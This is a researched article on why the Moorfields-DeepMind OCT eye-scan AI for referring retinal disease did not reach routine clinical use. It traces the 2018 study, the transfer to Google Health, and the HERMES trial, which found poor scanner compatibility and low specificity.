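# Pearse Keane on why the DeepMind eye-scan system did not quickly reach clinics

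## The 2018 eye-scan system and what was promised for it (2015 to 2018)

In August 2018 researchers at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and at DeepMind published a system that reads three-dimensional scans of the back of the eye and recommends how urgently a specialist should see the patient. DeepMind is a London artificial intelligence (AI) company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. On stored scans from Moorfields patients, the system's recommendations were correct about as often as those of the hospital's best retinal specialists. Yet in February 2025 Pearse Keane, the doctor who had proposed the work, said the algorithm was "still not in routine use" (Jones, *The human driving AI in ophthalmology*, 2025).

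Keane is a consultant ophthalmologist (a senior hospital eye doctor) at Moorfields and professor of artificial medical intelligence at University College London (UCL). He qualified in Dublin in 2002, then specialised in reading retinal scans, first at the Doheny Eye Institute in Los Angeles and later in London.

### Seven thousand urgent referrals

Age-related macular degeneration (AMD), the disease that prompted the project, damages the macula, the central part of the retina at the back of the eye. About four in five people with AMD have the "dry" form, according to Moorfields Eye Hospital's patient Q&A page, *Google DeepMind*. In the "wet" form, abnormal blood vessels grow, leak fluid and bleed, and can destroy central vision unless treatment starts quickly. Doctors treat wet AMD by injecting drugs into the eye. The Macular Society, a patients' charity, explained in the Royal College of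 Ophthalmologists' *Macular Society comment on NHS eye health services capacity and demand issues* (2016) that the drugs work best on new, immature vessels and less well once the macula has scarred.

Doctors rely heavily on optical coherence tomography (OCT) to diagnose wet AMD. OCT works much like ultrasound but uses light instead of sound. The machine shines near-infrared light into the eye, measures the reflections from the layers of tissue, and builds a three-dimensional image of the retina with detail down to about five thousandths of a millimetre.

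In Britain the first person to suspect the disease is often a high-street optometrist, and many optometry practices now own an OCT machine. The optometrist refers the patient to a hospital eye service, where a specialist reviews the scan and the history and decides on treatment. *Teleophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the protocol for a later trial of the system, lists the problems in this process as unnecessary referrals, mistaken diagnoses, the wrong level of urgency, repeated scans and late treatment. Some referrals go through a general practitioner, but optometrists can also refer suspected wet AMD directly. In London they can use Moorfields Eye Hospital's form, *URGENT Suspect wet AMD Referral (next working day)*, to send the case to the hospital with the scan attached.

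In a 2020 interview, Response-ability.tech's *Pearse Keane*, Keane explained his motive through one patient, Elaine Manna. She had lost the sight of her left eye to AMD before good treatment existed. In 2012 or 2013 her optician suspected wet AMD in the other eye and told her to see a specialist urgently. She went to her general practitioner and then received an appointment six weeks away. Keane said he would want his own mother treated in six days. Manna got into Moorfields in time and kept her sight, but experts recommend treatment within two weeks of the first symptoms, and hospitals often miss that target.

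The queue was long partly because most people in it did not have the disease. By Keane's own round figures, Moorfields received about 7,000 urgent referrals for possible wet AMD in 2016, and only about 800 of those patients had it. Some of the other 6,200 may have had another retinal disease, but they were all competing for the same urgent appointments. Keane also thought the queue unfair, because younger people pushed their way in while older patients waited politely and sometimes too long. In August 2018, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI algorithm that detects over 50 diseases from an eye scan* (2018), he argued that better scanners had made the problem worse, because their use had grown faster than the training of people who could interpret the images, and almost any abnormality on a scan now led to a referral.

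Eye clinics already handled nearly 10 million NHS appointments a year, close to a tenth of all outpatient visits. In early 2024 Keane was still telling optometrists that hospital eye doctors were "drowning" in patients, according to AOP's *Professor Pearse Keane on the transformative power of AI* (2024).

Keane wanted AI to read every scan and move the patients with the most dangerous disease to the front of the queue, so that they saw a specialist within days. Everyone else would still get an appointment, some weeks later.

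### The approach to DeepMind

Keane had no background in computer science, and the academics he first approached responded with what he called "shoulder shrugs". The expertise and computing power were mostly in large technology companies. In July 2015 he read a profile of DeepMind in *Wired* and noticed that two of its three founders had studied at UCL, the university Moorfields is affiliated with. He bought a one-month premium subscription to LinkedIn and wrote to one of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman. He told Suleyman that Moorfields was doing 1,000 OCT scans a day and asked whether they could build a system to pick out the people with sight-threatening disease. Suleyman replied, and a few days later Keane was in Suleyman's office. Keane attributes much of this to timing. DeepMind had done nothing in health at that point, and once the collaboration became public, the company was getting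 200 messages a week from doctors with similar ideas.

Moorfields' research office approved work on anonymised data on 16 October 2015, and the hospital announced the partnership in mid-2016. The hospital agreed to share about a million eye scans over five years. De Fauw, Keane and colleagues published the protocol as *Automated analysis of retinal imaging using machine learning techniques for computer vision* (2017). It described an exploratory study of existing scans, with no contact with patients and no change to anyone's care. If the study succeeded, the researchers planned to apply for further permission and eventually to investigate performance in a clinical setting.

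### How the system reads a scan

The resulting system consists of two neural networks. A neural network is a program whose internal settings developers adjust by training it on examples. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues described the system's two networks in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (*Nature Medicine*, 2018).

The first is a segmentation network, which assigns each point in the raw OCT scan to one of 15 classes: normal tissue such as the layers of the retina, signs of disease such as fluid within or beneath the retina, and flaws in the image such as those caused by a blink. The output is a three-dimensional map of the eye. To train the network, eye doctors traced the tissues by hand on 877 scans. They marked only three to five of the 128 slices in each scan, which let them cover many patients and diseases with about as much work as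 tracing 21 scans in full.

The second network, a classifier, takes the map as input, not the scan itself. It produces probabilities for a set of diagnoses, and one of the four referral categories that Moorfields used: urgent, semi-urgent, routine, or observation only. Wet AMD and other diseases in which abnormal vessels grow under the retina count as urgent. The network was trained on maps that the first network had made from 14,884 scans of 7,621 patients. Staff had labelled these with diagnoses and referral decisions, partly by an automated search of the notes.

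Some parts of a scan are ambiguous even to experts. The researchers therefore trained five versions of each network, ran each version of the second network on all five maps from the first, and averaged the 25 results. A doctor can see from the maps where the five versions disagree. DeepMind emphasized this in 2018 because doctors distrust a program that doesn't show the grounds for its answers.

Splitting the system into two stages did not make it more accurate. When De Fauw and colleagues trained a single network to go straight from scan to referral, its error rate was the same, 5.5%. They kept the two stages because a doctor can inspect the map the first network produces, and because the system should be easier to adapt to another make of scanner. Scanners from different manufacturers produce images with different contrast and resolution, but a pocket of fluid means the same thing whichever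 machine recorded it. So only the first network should need retraining for a new machine, and the second, trained on nearly 15,000 scans, could stay as it was.

The researchers had trained the system on scans from Topcon machines, then tested it on scans of 116 patients from a Heidelberg Spectralis, the second most common type of scanner at Moorfields. It got 46.6% of the referrals wrong, because the first network was labelling the unfamiliar appearance of the tissue as extra layers of retina. After doctors traced slices from 152 Spectralis scans and the team retrained only that network, the error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of the 116 patients. With so few patients, this does not show that the system worked better on the Spectralis than on the Topcon scanners. On a small set of scans from a third make, a Zeiss Cirrus, the error rate fell from 16.4% to 9.8% after retraining with six scans.

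DeepMind concluded from this, in *A major milestone for the treatment of eye disease* (2018), that the technology "can be easily applied to different types of eye scanners". That is fair if it refers to the effort of retraining. DeepMind's research lead for health, Trevor Back, said that a system without the middle step would need tens or even hundreds of thousands of scans from each new machine, according to Axios' *Google-developed AI can read eye scans as well as humans*. The single network in the study worked with 14,884, so the upper end of that range looks high. But "easily" omits that the system could be wrong almost half the time (46.6%) on a scanner it had not been prepared for, and that preparing it took hand-traced scans from that scanner, a second round of training and a fresh test.

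### The comparison with specialists

For the main test, the researchers used scans from 997 patients who had come to Moorfields with disturbed vision, none of which had been used in training. They marked each answer right or wrong against a reference standard, an independent expert judgement of the best referral based on the final diagnosis in the patient's later records. Eight Moorfields clinicians then judged the same scans. Four were consultant retinal specialists with 11.5 to 21 years' experience, and four were hospital optometrists with special training in retinal disease.

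The system chose the wrong category for 55 of the 997 patients, an error rate of 5.5%, which is the source of the "94% accuracy" in the publicity. The two best specialists, working from the OCT scan alone, were wrong 6.7% and 6.8% of the time, not significantly different from the system. The other six clinicians did significantly worse.

However, clinicians do not normally work from the scan alone. In a second session, the eight clinicians in the study also had a photograph of the retina and a summary of the patient's notes. Five then performed about as well as the system, which still had only the scan, and three remained significantly worse. It is fair to say that the system matched the specialists in both sessions, but the claim in some headlines that it beat the doctors fits only the first.

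Because some errors do more harm than others, the researchers also weighted them, giving the heaviest penalty for sending a patient with wet AMD away for observation. The system's average penalty was lower than that of any of the eight clinicians, and it never made that worst error. The *South China Morning Post* reported this as "zero false negatives", which is a broader claim than the study supports. The system put no urgent patient in the observation category, but it could still have put one in the semi-urgent or routine category.

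DeepMind staff built the system and helped run the test, and Keane was a paid contractor for the company at the time, as the paper discloses. Outsiders could not rerun the system because DeepMind did not release the code, parts of which were proprietary.

### The limits of stored scans

The 2018 test was a retrospective study, so it used scans that staff had already collected, in the course of ordinary care between 2012 and 2017. A prospective study, by contrast, enrols patients and collects new data under a plan fixed in advance. The one real advantage of the retrospective design was that the researchers could look up what had turned out to be wrong with each patient. The scans were more varied than those in most earlier work, since they came from 32 Moorfields sites and 37 machines.

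But the researchers chose which scans to include. They left out conditions with fewer than ten cases, scans they could not label with a diagnosis, and scans too poor to read. They reasoned correctly that a clinic would repeat a bad scan, but a system in daily use still has to recognise one. All the patients had already reached a hospital. The optometrists in the comparison were hospital staff with specialist training, so the study did not measure the system against the people sending Moorfields its 7,000 urgent referrals.

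The mix of patients also matters, because a larger share of a test's alarms are false when fewer patients have the disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients who need referral that a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of patients who do not need referral that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose a test scores 95% on both. Among Keane's 7,000 referrals, it would flag 760 of the 800 real cases and wrongly flag 310 of the other 6,200 patients, so most of its alarms would be right. Among 7,000 people of whom only 70 have the disease, it would flag about 67 of the 70 and about 347 people who do not have it, so five alarms in six would be false. In the 2018 test set, a quarter of the patients were urgent cases. The share would be much smaller at an optician's practice, where many people come in for a routine check.

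A study of stored scans cannot show whether patients get treatment sooner or whether clinicians would follow the system's recommendations. De Fauw and colleagues said the next step was to seek this evidence in a randomised controlled trial. Han and colleagues, including Keane, still wrote in 2022 that a prospective study "is required to demonstrate its value in practice". They were planning to do one, a trial called HERMES.

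### The promises of August 2018

In August 2018 the system was a proof of concept, which showed with research code and stored data that the method could work. Before a hospital could rely on it for patients, it had to become a medical device. The law defines a medical device as a product intended for diagnosis or treatment, including software with that purpose. Before selling a device, the maker has to show that it is safe and works as intended. In Europe a device that meets the rules carries a CE mark. In the United States the equivalent for many devices is clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Keane told Jones in 2025 that turning research software into a medical device means rewriting the code so that every line is reliable and documented, and gathering clinical evidence in different regions.

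In its announcement of 13 August 2018, DeepMind called the results early and wrote that the research still had to become a product and then go through "rigorous clinical trials and regulatory approval". If the trials succeeded, Moorfields' clinicians could use the system free of charge for an initial five years at all 30 of the hospital's UK sites, which saw 300,000 patients a year. Moorfields made the same promise in *DeepMind Updates* (2019), a page that collects its announcements. There the promise applied to "an eventual, regulatory-approved product", so the five years would begin only once such a product existed.

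Whether or not the system was approved, Moorfields owned the database of scans that DeepMind had paid to clean and label, which nine other studies were already using. It could also use the trained model in its own non-commercial research.

In a video that Moorfields released with the results, Keane described his hope that a person could walk into a high-street optician's, have an OCT scan, and learn from the algorithm at the earliest stage that something was seriously wrong. He gave no date for this, and neither DeepMind nor Moorfields gave one for the product. The only public date was for prospective trials, which the partners planned to start in 2019, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in KFF Health News' *Google's DeepMind AI Not Only Identifies Eye Diseases But Goes Step Further*. By September 2019, the agreements had passed from DeepMind to Google Health.

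## From research code to product under Google Health (2018 to 2021)

In June 2019 Keane said in Optometry Today's *Beautiful mind* that anything commercially available was "probably a year or two away" but "certainly not five years away". That implied a product by mid-2021, or mid-2024 at the latest, but none had appeared by either date. In June 2025 he told Evans, for *Cascading Algorithms* (2025), that nothing he had worked on was yet part of real-world clinical care.

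Keane had grounds for optimism in 2019. At the start of that year he had an OCT scan of his own eyes and received the AI's analysis within minutes, which he called a "spine-tingling moment". In late March researchers demonstrated the algorithm live at the Wired Health conference in London, where it processed a scan in less than 30 seconds, according to Science Business' *DeepMind's AI doctor predicted to transform eye disease diagnosis* (2019). A live demonstration is good evidence of speed but poor evidence of how often a system will be wrong on new patients. By June, Keane said, the refined version performed as well as the original, with less computing power and in a fraction of the time. The 2018 version had combined 25 results for every scan, which left plenty of room to reduce computing, but Keane did not say what the engineers had changed and gave no accuracy figures for the new version.

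The plan was to start in the NHS's rapid access macular clinics, the hospital clinics that take urgent referrals for suspected wet AMD. Their patients resemble those in the 2018 study, so these clinics would have been an easier place to start than the high-street optician Keane had described in the Moorfields video.

### The concept car

By 2020 Keane was speaking less confidently about the same work. He told Response-ability.tech that a few years earlier he had been "very naive" in thinking that an algorithm was ready to use once a paper showed it working. He had expected the paper to be the challenging part, but it turned out to be "the easy part".

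This does not quite explain Keane's 2019 forecast of "a year or two", because by then he was already saying publicly that engineers had to rewrite the code and that clinical trials and approval were still to come. He had the tasks roughly right but misjudged how long they would take.

Keane usually explained the tasks by comparing the research system to a concept car. He made the comparison at Wired Health in March 2019 and expanded on it in the 2020 interview. A prototype built to break the land speed record makes one or two runs, with engineers standing by to adjust every part. A car manufactured in millions and shipped around the world has to run safely without those engineers. Similarly, the 2018 system had to perform on one collection of scans with the people who built it at hand, while a product would have to perform every day in clinics where nobody knew how the code worked.

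The comparison fits the engineering better than the medical evidence. A car that runs well in London will probably run well in Madrid, but an AI system trained on patients in London has to be tested on patients in Madrid before anyone knows whether it works there.

Much of the engineering work was on the code. Keane said in 2020 that experimental code is "in no way ready to be used in the real world", and that developers had to rewrite it to run faster on much less computing power. He had described that as already done in June 2019, so in 2020 he may have been listing everything the job involved, not only what was left. Speed matters because clinics are busy, and Keane told Evans that a system that kept an ophthalmologist waiting five or ten minutes for an answer would be "a hard sell".

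The developers also had to meet what Keane called good manufacturing practice. Medical device companies work under a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and changing a product, with records that an inspector can check. Researchers seldom work this way, because they write code to get a result and change it as they go. Keane therefore speaks of having to "reconstruct" research code inside a quality management system, which is a larger job than tidying it up. His 2025 remark to Jones about reliable, documented code repeats a point he made five years earlier. It applies to any research code and does not identify a specific problem with this system.

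Keane also wanted to know how well the system would work in other parts of Britain, in other countries, and on patients whose disease looked slightly different. Eye diseases affect men and women, age groups and ethnic groups differently, and a system can do badly on groups with few patients in its training data. He said that in a later Moorfields dataset of patients with AMD, 55% were white British or Irish, 10% Asian, 2% Black and 33% "other". He compared this favourably with the main clinical trials of AMD treatments, in which 98 or 99% of patients were white. But he conceded that a Black patient would not find 2% very reassuring, even though macular degeneration is less common in people with darker skin. The 33% is also a weakness, since "other" leaves unclear which groups the data covered.

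As a remedy, he described a set of validation studies with partners on every continent. If the system did worse in one place, the developers would find out early and add training data from there. He did not name the partners or say when the studies would finish. A clinical validation process was already under way in June 2019, when he made his forecast.

All of this work supported the applications for a CE mark and FDA clearance. Keane said in 2020 that the manufacturing practices and approvals were "the things that are taking a long time now", and he offered no new date. That November, in The Irish Times' *Irish researcher develops AI to help prevent sight loss* (2020), he said of the 2018 system, "That was the concept car", and called the stage they had reached much harder. The same article says the tool was already reducing the incidence of AMD, which cannot be right, because the system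 was not in clinical use and reading a scan can detect AMD but does not prevent it.

### The handover to Google

While this work went on, the project moved to a different part of Alphabet. On 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the team behind Streams, DeepMind's mobile app for hospital doctors and nurses, would join Google. They cited the detection of eye disease as a research advance but did not say who would turn the eye-scan system into a product. BloombergQuint's *Google Merges DeepMind Health App With Other AI Efforts* reported that employees who worked on clinical evaluations of algorithms would also move. They would join Google Health, a new division under David Feinberg meant to bring together health projects from across the company.

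In the same month, Moorfields Eye Hospital announced that the data used to train the AI would move to Google's cloud. Researchers in Britain and the United States would have access at first, and the arrangement might later extend to Google's facilities elsewhere. The hospital said the research needed more processing power. DeepMind wrote in *Predicting eye disease with Moorfields Eye Hospital* that it needed the power for a new project on predicting disease, which was harder than recognising disease already present. The move was therefore at least partly for new research, and does not by itself show that the 2018 system was getting closer to the clinic.

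The formal transfer took another ten months, and Keane made his forecast during that time. On 18 September 2019, DeepMind announced in *DeepMind's health team joins Google Health* (2019) that the move was complete. The company said the delay was due to its hospital partners needing time to ask questions and decide whether to continue. It saw "enormous potential in continuing, and scaling" the work with Moorfields and two other research partners, but gave no timetable for an eye-scan product. Digital Health reported in *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019) that five of DeepMind's six NHS partners had transferred their agreements. The sixth, Yeovil District Hospital, had decided that it did not need Streams.

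Keane welcomed the change, saying in the hospital's announcement that he was "tremendously excited" to work with Google Health on developing the system "so it can be used by patients all around the world". Moorfields expected to draw on Google's resources and expertise, which the research system seemed to need.

When DeepMind announced the move in 2018, the legal scholar Julia Powles objected that the company had promised never to connect people's identifiable health data to Google, and called the decision "trust demolition", as Packt Hub reported. Moorfields had removed names, dates of birth and patient numbers from its scans, but Keane acknowledged that re-identification was still possible in theory.

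Keane answered partly by citing the contract terms, which barred DeepMind and Google from linking the scans to other data or trying to identify anyone. A company that broke those terms risked large fines under data protection law. He also cited his openness about the collaboration. He had given more than 200 public talks about it, according to UCD Discovery's *Transforming Healthcare using Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and he told the journalist Chloe Kent that only ten or fifteen people had asked to opt out of the hospital's research.

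### What came of the partnership

The main scientific result after the handover was a second AI system. *Predicting conversion to wet age-related macular degeneration using deep learning* (2020), by Yim, Chopra and colleagues, describes a system trained to predict from OCT scans whether people with wet AMD in one eye would develop it in the other. Keane hoped it could become an early warning system and help researchers plan trials of preventive treatment in eyes at high risk. Digital Health's *DeepMind AI system detects risk of developing serious eye condition* (2020) described the system as not yet ready for clinical practice and quoted Keane as saying, "We haven't solved AMD". A clinical trial was due in 2021, according to NIHR Evidence's *Artificial intelligence predicts development of wet AMD*. Like the first system, this one was a proof of concept and faced the same long list of tasks.

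Work on the original system continued for some time. In MedCity's *Q&A*, an undated interview from after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, Keane said he and his colleagues were "now working with Google Health to make this into a product". There is little public information about the work after that.

In August 2021 Google broke up the Google Health division. Feinberg left to run Cerner, a company that sells electronic medical records. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google is winding down its healthcare division* (2021), Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff in a memo that they would move to other parts of the company. Dean said publicly that some teams would work better closer to Google's product groups, while the company went on "nurturing some earlier stage products and research efforts". Mukherjee quotes him in *Google Health is being dismantled, but Big Tech's quixotic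 health ambitions persist* (2021) but does not mention the eye-scan system, which could have belonged in either of Dean's groups or in neither.

The original research agreement with Moorfields, signed in 2016 for five years, would also have run out in 2021. The hospital replaced it with new agreements in September 2019 and did not announce whether these had a different end date. Under the hospital's published terms, DeepMind was to destroy its copy of the data when the research finished and give the hospital a certificate to prove it. The hospital's pages on the partnership mention no certificate or end to the work, and their latest news is the transfer to Google Health.

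In February 2022 Han and colleagues wrote that Moorfields was using the algorithm "independently" for research, as the 2018 terms allowed. In 2025, when Moorfields Eye Hospital announced the founding of Keane's company Cascader, it still described the diagnostic algorithms developed there as "currently used for research purposes only". There is no sign that the system ever received a CE mark or FDA clearance, so the five years of free use promised to Moorfields had not begun.

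The hospital also kept the computing infrastructure and data-preparation skills it had built up with DeepMind. In October 2019 it used them to found INSIGHT, a partnership with University Hospitals Birmingham that gives approved researchers access to eye scans and linked records. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *INSIGHT* describes the collection as the largest of its kind in the world.

Neither Google nor Moorfields appears to have said publicly why no product followed. The reorganisation and the scheduled end of the agreement fell in the same year, but that timing is not evidence that either one stopped the work. Alphabet was able to get an eye-care AI approved. Verily, its life sciences company, had worked with Google on a separate algorithm for diabetic eye disease, and MedTech Dive reported that the algorithm had a CE mark and was in use at a hospital in Madurai, India. Google has since reported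 more than 600,000 screenings with its diabetic retinopathy model and licensed it to partners in India and Thailand. That model looks for one disease in photographs of the retina, a narrower task than that of the Moorfields-DeepMind OCT system, so its success does not show that the OCT system was nearly ready.

### Why Keane thinks industry is necessary

In 2020, before the division broke up, Keane told Response-ability.tech that it was "completely naive" to think an academic could train a clinical AI system and then have millions of people use it. A university group can collect data, train a model and publish the results. It usually lacks the engineers to rebuild the code to a manufacturer's standard, and the staff to take it through approval in several countries and support it afterwards.

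When he said this, his partner was one of the richest technology companies in the world, and that partnership did not produce an approved product. His experience supports the view that a company is necessary, but also shows that having one is not enough. Keane said the partner could be a multinational, a start-up, or a spinout (a new company formed to develop an institution's own research). Each had advantages and drawbacks, he said, but "ultimately you have to work with industry" to get a commercial product to patients.

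## Testing the system on new patients (2018 to 2025)

Two weeks after DeepMind announced the eye-scan results in August 2018, Keane published an editorial on the evidence a medical AI system should have. He wrote it with Eric Topol, an American cardiologist who writes widely about technology in medicine. In *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis*, Keane and Topol (2018) complained that clinical researchers knew too little about the "AI Chasm", the gap between developing a sound algorithm and using it in practice. They listed much the same tasks that Keane later explained with his concept car. The list was published ten months before he forecast a product within "a year or two".

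In the editorial, Keane and Topol also distinguished accuracy from benefit. A prospective accuracy study measures how often a system is right about new patients, but not whether those patients keep more of their sight. To measure benefit, they wanted trials in which the system affects some patients' care and not others', though they accepted that such trials would not always be feasible. As a warning, they cited software designed to help radiologists find breast cancer. The FDA approved it in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people. A large study later found that it did not make diagnosis more accurate and might lead to missed cancers.

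### The diabetic eye-screening trial

Keane and Topol were commenting on a trial of IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives its answer without a doctor checking it. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care offices, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. The system's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%.

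An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues expected the drop, because the experts who set the reference standard had wider and better photographs than the system did, and the researchers were less able to pick convenient cases.

Keane and Topol called the trial a milestone but found weaknesses in it. The 85% target for sensitivity fell within the confidence interval (81.8% to 91.2%), so the true figure could have been below the target. Sensitivity dropped to 80.7% when all 40 participants without an expert grading were counted as errors. The system also tested for only one disease and needed a particular camera, which cost about $18,000.

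The FDA approved IDx-DR in April 2018, and national reimbursement followed in 2021, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, a report on a later trial. The system's narrow design probably helped. With one camera and software that prompted staff to retake photographs when needed, it could give an answer for 96% of the participants whose photographs the experts had graded.

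Liu, Faes and colleagues, including Keane, reviewed 82 studies in *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases from medical imaging* (2019). Only 14 had compared an AI system with health professionals on the same cases from outside the training data, and in those the two did about equally well. In 2020 an international group published CONSORT-AI, an extension of the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. Under the extension, researchers should state, among other things, which version of the algorithm they used and how they handled poor or missing input data. Input data was a serious problem for the Moorfields-DeepMind system.

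### How HERMES worked

The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funder, paid for HERMES, the prospective trial of that system. Moorfields sponsored the trial, Keane's colleague Konstantinos Balaskas led it, and Keane was a co-author.

The trial mainly tested teleophthalmology, in which an optometrist sends the scan and notes electronically for a hospital specialist to review. The researchers randomly assigned 13 high-street practices to teleophthalmology and 13 to their usual way of referring. The patients were adults whose optometrist already suspected retinal disease. In the teleophthalmology group, the hospital replied within 48 hours, and its decision replaced the optometrist's.

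Two graders at Moorfields' reading centre established the right answer for each patient from the scan, a photograph of the retina, and a summary of the patient's age, eyesight, symptoms and medical history. A senior retinal specialist settled disagreements. Expert opinion at the time of referral is weaker evidence of what was wrong with the eye than the later records used in 2018, but it is closer to the decision a clinic has to make.

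The researchers also ran the Moorfields-DeepMind system on the scans and recorded its recommendations, but nobody acted on them, as Han and colleagues had specified in the protocol. HERMES was a randomised trial of remote review by people, and it separately studied the AI's accuracy.

### What remote review by specialists achieved

Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease*, analysed 294 participants. Practices using the ordinary route referred 38 people urgently, 24 of whom did not need an urgent appointment. With teleophthalmology, only 1 of the 27 people referred urgently did not need one. The teleophthalmology specialists also gave an urgent referral to 96.3% of the patients who needed one, compared with 73.7% in the ordinary practices.

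The trial found much less room for improvement in the total number of referrals. The researchers had based their plans on a 2018 Moorfields audit in which 70% of retinal referrals were unnecessary, according to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Tele-opHthalmology-enablEd and ARtificial Intelligence-ready referral pathway for coMmunity optomEtry referralS* (2023), a later version of the protocol. They hoped to reduce this to 40%. But only 10 of the 125 patients referred by the ordinary practices (8%) did not need to go to hospital at all, compared with 2 of 124 with teleophthalmology. Most of the unnecessary work came from classifying routine cases as urgent.

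Keane had gone to DeepMind because of false urgent referrals. In HERMES, specialists removed nearly all of them by looking at the scan before anyone booked a visit. This still uses specialists' scarce time, but the researchers' economic model estimated a net benefit of £992 per patient. Patients also waited an average of 53 days for a consultation instead of 89, though this comparison is less reliable because the researchers excluded teleophthalmology cases that outside factors had delayed.

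### What the AI could read

The AI could process scans from only 204 of the 396 participants (52%) in the accuracy study. That study also included patients from outside the randomised comparison, which had 294 participants.

Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025) give two technical reasons in the full trial report, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*. The system, which they call "Octane", supported scanners from two manufacturers, and even then it could not process the size or format of 30% of the images. The 204 participants came from 17 of the 29 practices, 201 of them from just 14. Whether the system could read a patient's scan therefore depended heavily on which optician the patient had visited.

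Blurred scans explain little of this, because the trial had already excluded people whose optometrist could not get a clear scan. The files were also generally readable. Patel, Abdi and colleagues report in *What are the experiences of teleophthalmology in optometric referral pathways?* that the trial's referral platform could open full scans from several manufacturers and display them to a doctor.

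Developers had to retrain the system for each new make of scanner, as they did in 2018, so using it on a high street with many makes would mean retraining it repeatedly. In February 2023 Moorfields Eye Hospital described the system as "not commercialised" and added a second AI, developed by its own staff, to the study plan. The hospital expected its own models to adapt more easily to different scanners and to reduce its dependence on "Big Tech". The scientific summary of the trial gives results only for the Moorfields-DeepMind system.

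### What it recommended

On the scans it could read, the system's sensitivity for any referral was 96.4% and its specificity was 20.0%. The counts in this table are reconstructed from those percentages.

| | Experts: refer | Experts: do not refer |
|---|---|---|
| AI: refer | 163 | 28 |
| AI: do not refer | 6 | 7 |

The system correctly referred 163 of the 169 patients who needed to go to hospital, but it also referred 28 of the 35 who did not. Its recommendations matched the experts' for 170 of the 204 patients, and sending everyone to hospital would have matched for 169. The system was therefore almost useless as a filter in this group. It would have kept 13 people away from hospital, 6 of whom needed to go.

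Only 35 people needed no referral, so the estimate of specificity is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 8% to 37%. Even at 37%, the system would have referred most of them. These were also hard cases, because an optometrist had seen something suspicious in each one. The system referred four in five of these people, but it would not necessarily refer as large a share of people with healthy eyes. HERMES did not enrol people whose routine check raised no suspicion, so it did not test the walk-in check that Keane had hoped for in 2018.

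The system did better at keeping non-urgent patients out of the urgent queue, with a specificity of 90% for urgent referral, but its sensitivity was 74%. By the same kind of reconstruction, it recognised 20 of 27 urgent cases and wrongly classed 17 others as urgent. Missing about a quarter of urgent cases is serious when the disease may be wet AMD, even if those patients still get a routine appointment.

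Sharma and colleagues also compared the system with the people making the decisions. In the ordinary practices, 66.7% of its urgent recommendations were wrong, close to the optometrists' 62.5%. In the teleophthalmology group, 25% of its urgent recommendations were wrong, compared with none of the specialists'. These percentages imply that the AI made only 12 urgent recommendations in each group, so they are rough. In a larger comparison of patients who did need referral, the AI chose the wrong urgency for 14.8% and the human assessors for 2.8%.

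This was well short of what the researchers had expected. Citing the 2018 results, they had planned the size of the study assuming the system could be up to 95% accurate. In the reconstruction, it was correct for 83% of patients on the simpler question of whether to refer them at all.

### The case for the system

The AI had only the scan, while the graders and hospital specialists it was compared with also had the patient's history. A scan can show fluid under the retina, but not whether the patient's sight changed last week or has been stable for years. But in the 2018 study, the system also lacked the history and still kept up with specialists who had it, so missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

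The system also followed fixed referral rules, whereas clinicians took account of the patient's circumstances and preferences. The trial protocol treated most referrals for dry AMD as unnecessary, because an optometrist can usually monitor it. A system whose rules send every patient with dry AMD to hospital can therefore make unnecessary referrals even when it reads the scans correctly. The Ophthalmologist, a trade magazine, also says that referral decisions may depend on local arrangements as well as the image, and gives this as one reason why AI for OCT scans has spread less easily than AI for diabetic screening.

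To see how much the rules mattered, Sharma and colleagues marked the system's answers again by its own rules. Every referral it had made now counted as correct. This suggests that many of its apparent errors were disagreements about whom to refer rather than misreadings of the scan.

This test was lenient, however, and the researchers added it after the planned analysis. The published percentages imply that only 9 of the 204 patients needed no referral under the system's rules, so sending everyone to hospital would have been right for the other 195. The system did not refer 4 patients who should have been referred under its own rules.

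Even when judged by its own rules, the system chose the wrong urgency for 9.4% of patients in the comparison with hospital specialists, who did so for 1.6%. In the comparison with optometrists, both were wrong about 22.7% of patients. The system detected 68.1% of the diagnoses the experts made, or 82.6% when judged by those rules.

Developers could rewrite the referral rules for high-street use without retraining the network that reads the scan. New rules would not have helped the 192 participants whose scans the system could not process.

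### Fitting the work into practices

A referral system also has to suit the people who use it. Between December 2021 and May 2022, Patel and colleagues interviewed 41 people involved in HERMES: 17 patients, 18 optometrists and 6 hospital eye doctors. The interviews were about teleophthalmology, not the AI, but an AI that reads scans from high-street optometrists would need much the same equipment and connections.

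Interviewees liked the idea, and optometrists particularly wanted feedback. Under the ordinary arrangements, optometrists often learned what had happened to a patient only when the patient came back, sometimes a year later. One said they could not find out that a case had not been urgent unless the hospital replied. Patients were generally happy to avoid a hospital visit if someone promptly told them why they did not need one, but this did not always happen, and some were left worrying about their eyes.

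Optometrists worried mainly about the price of a scanner, training, unreliable networks and the time it took to complete a referral. Their standard NHS contract did not cover OCT scans, so a practice could be doing extra work for the hospital without pay. The interviews may make the system look more popular than it would be elsewhere, because all six hospital doctors were already taking part in the trial.

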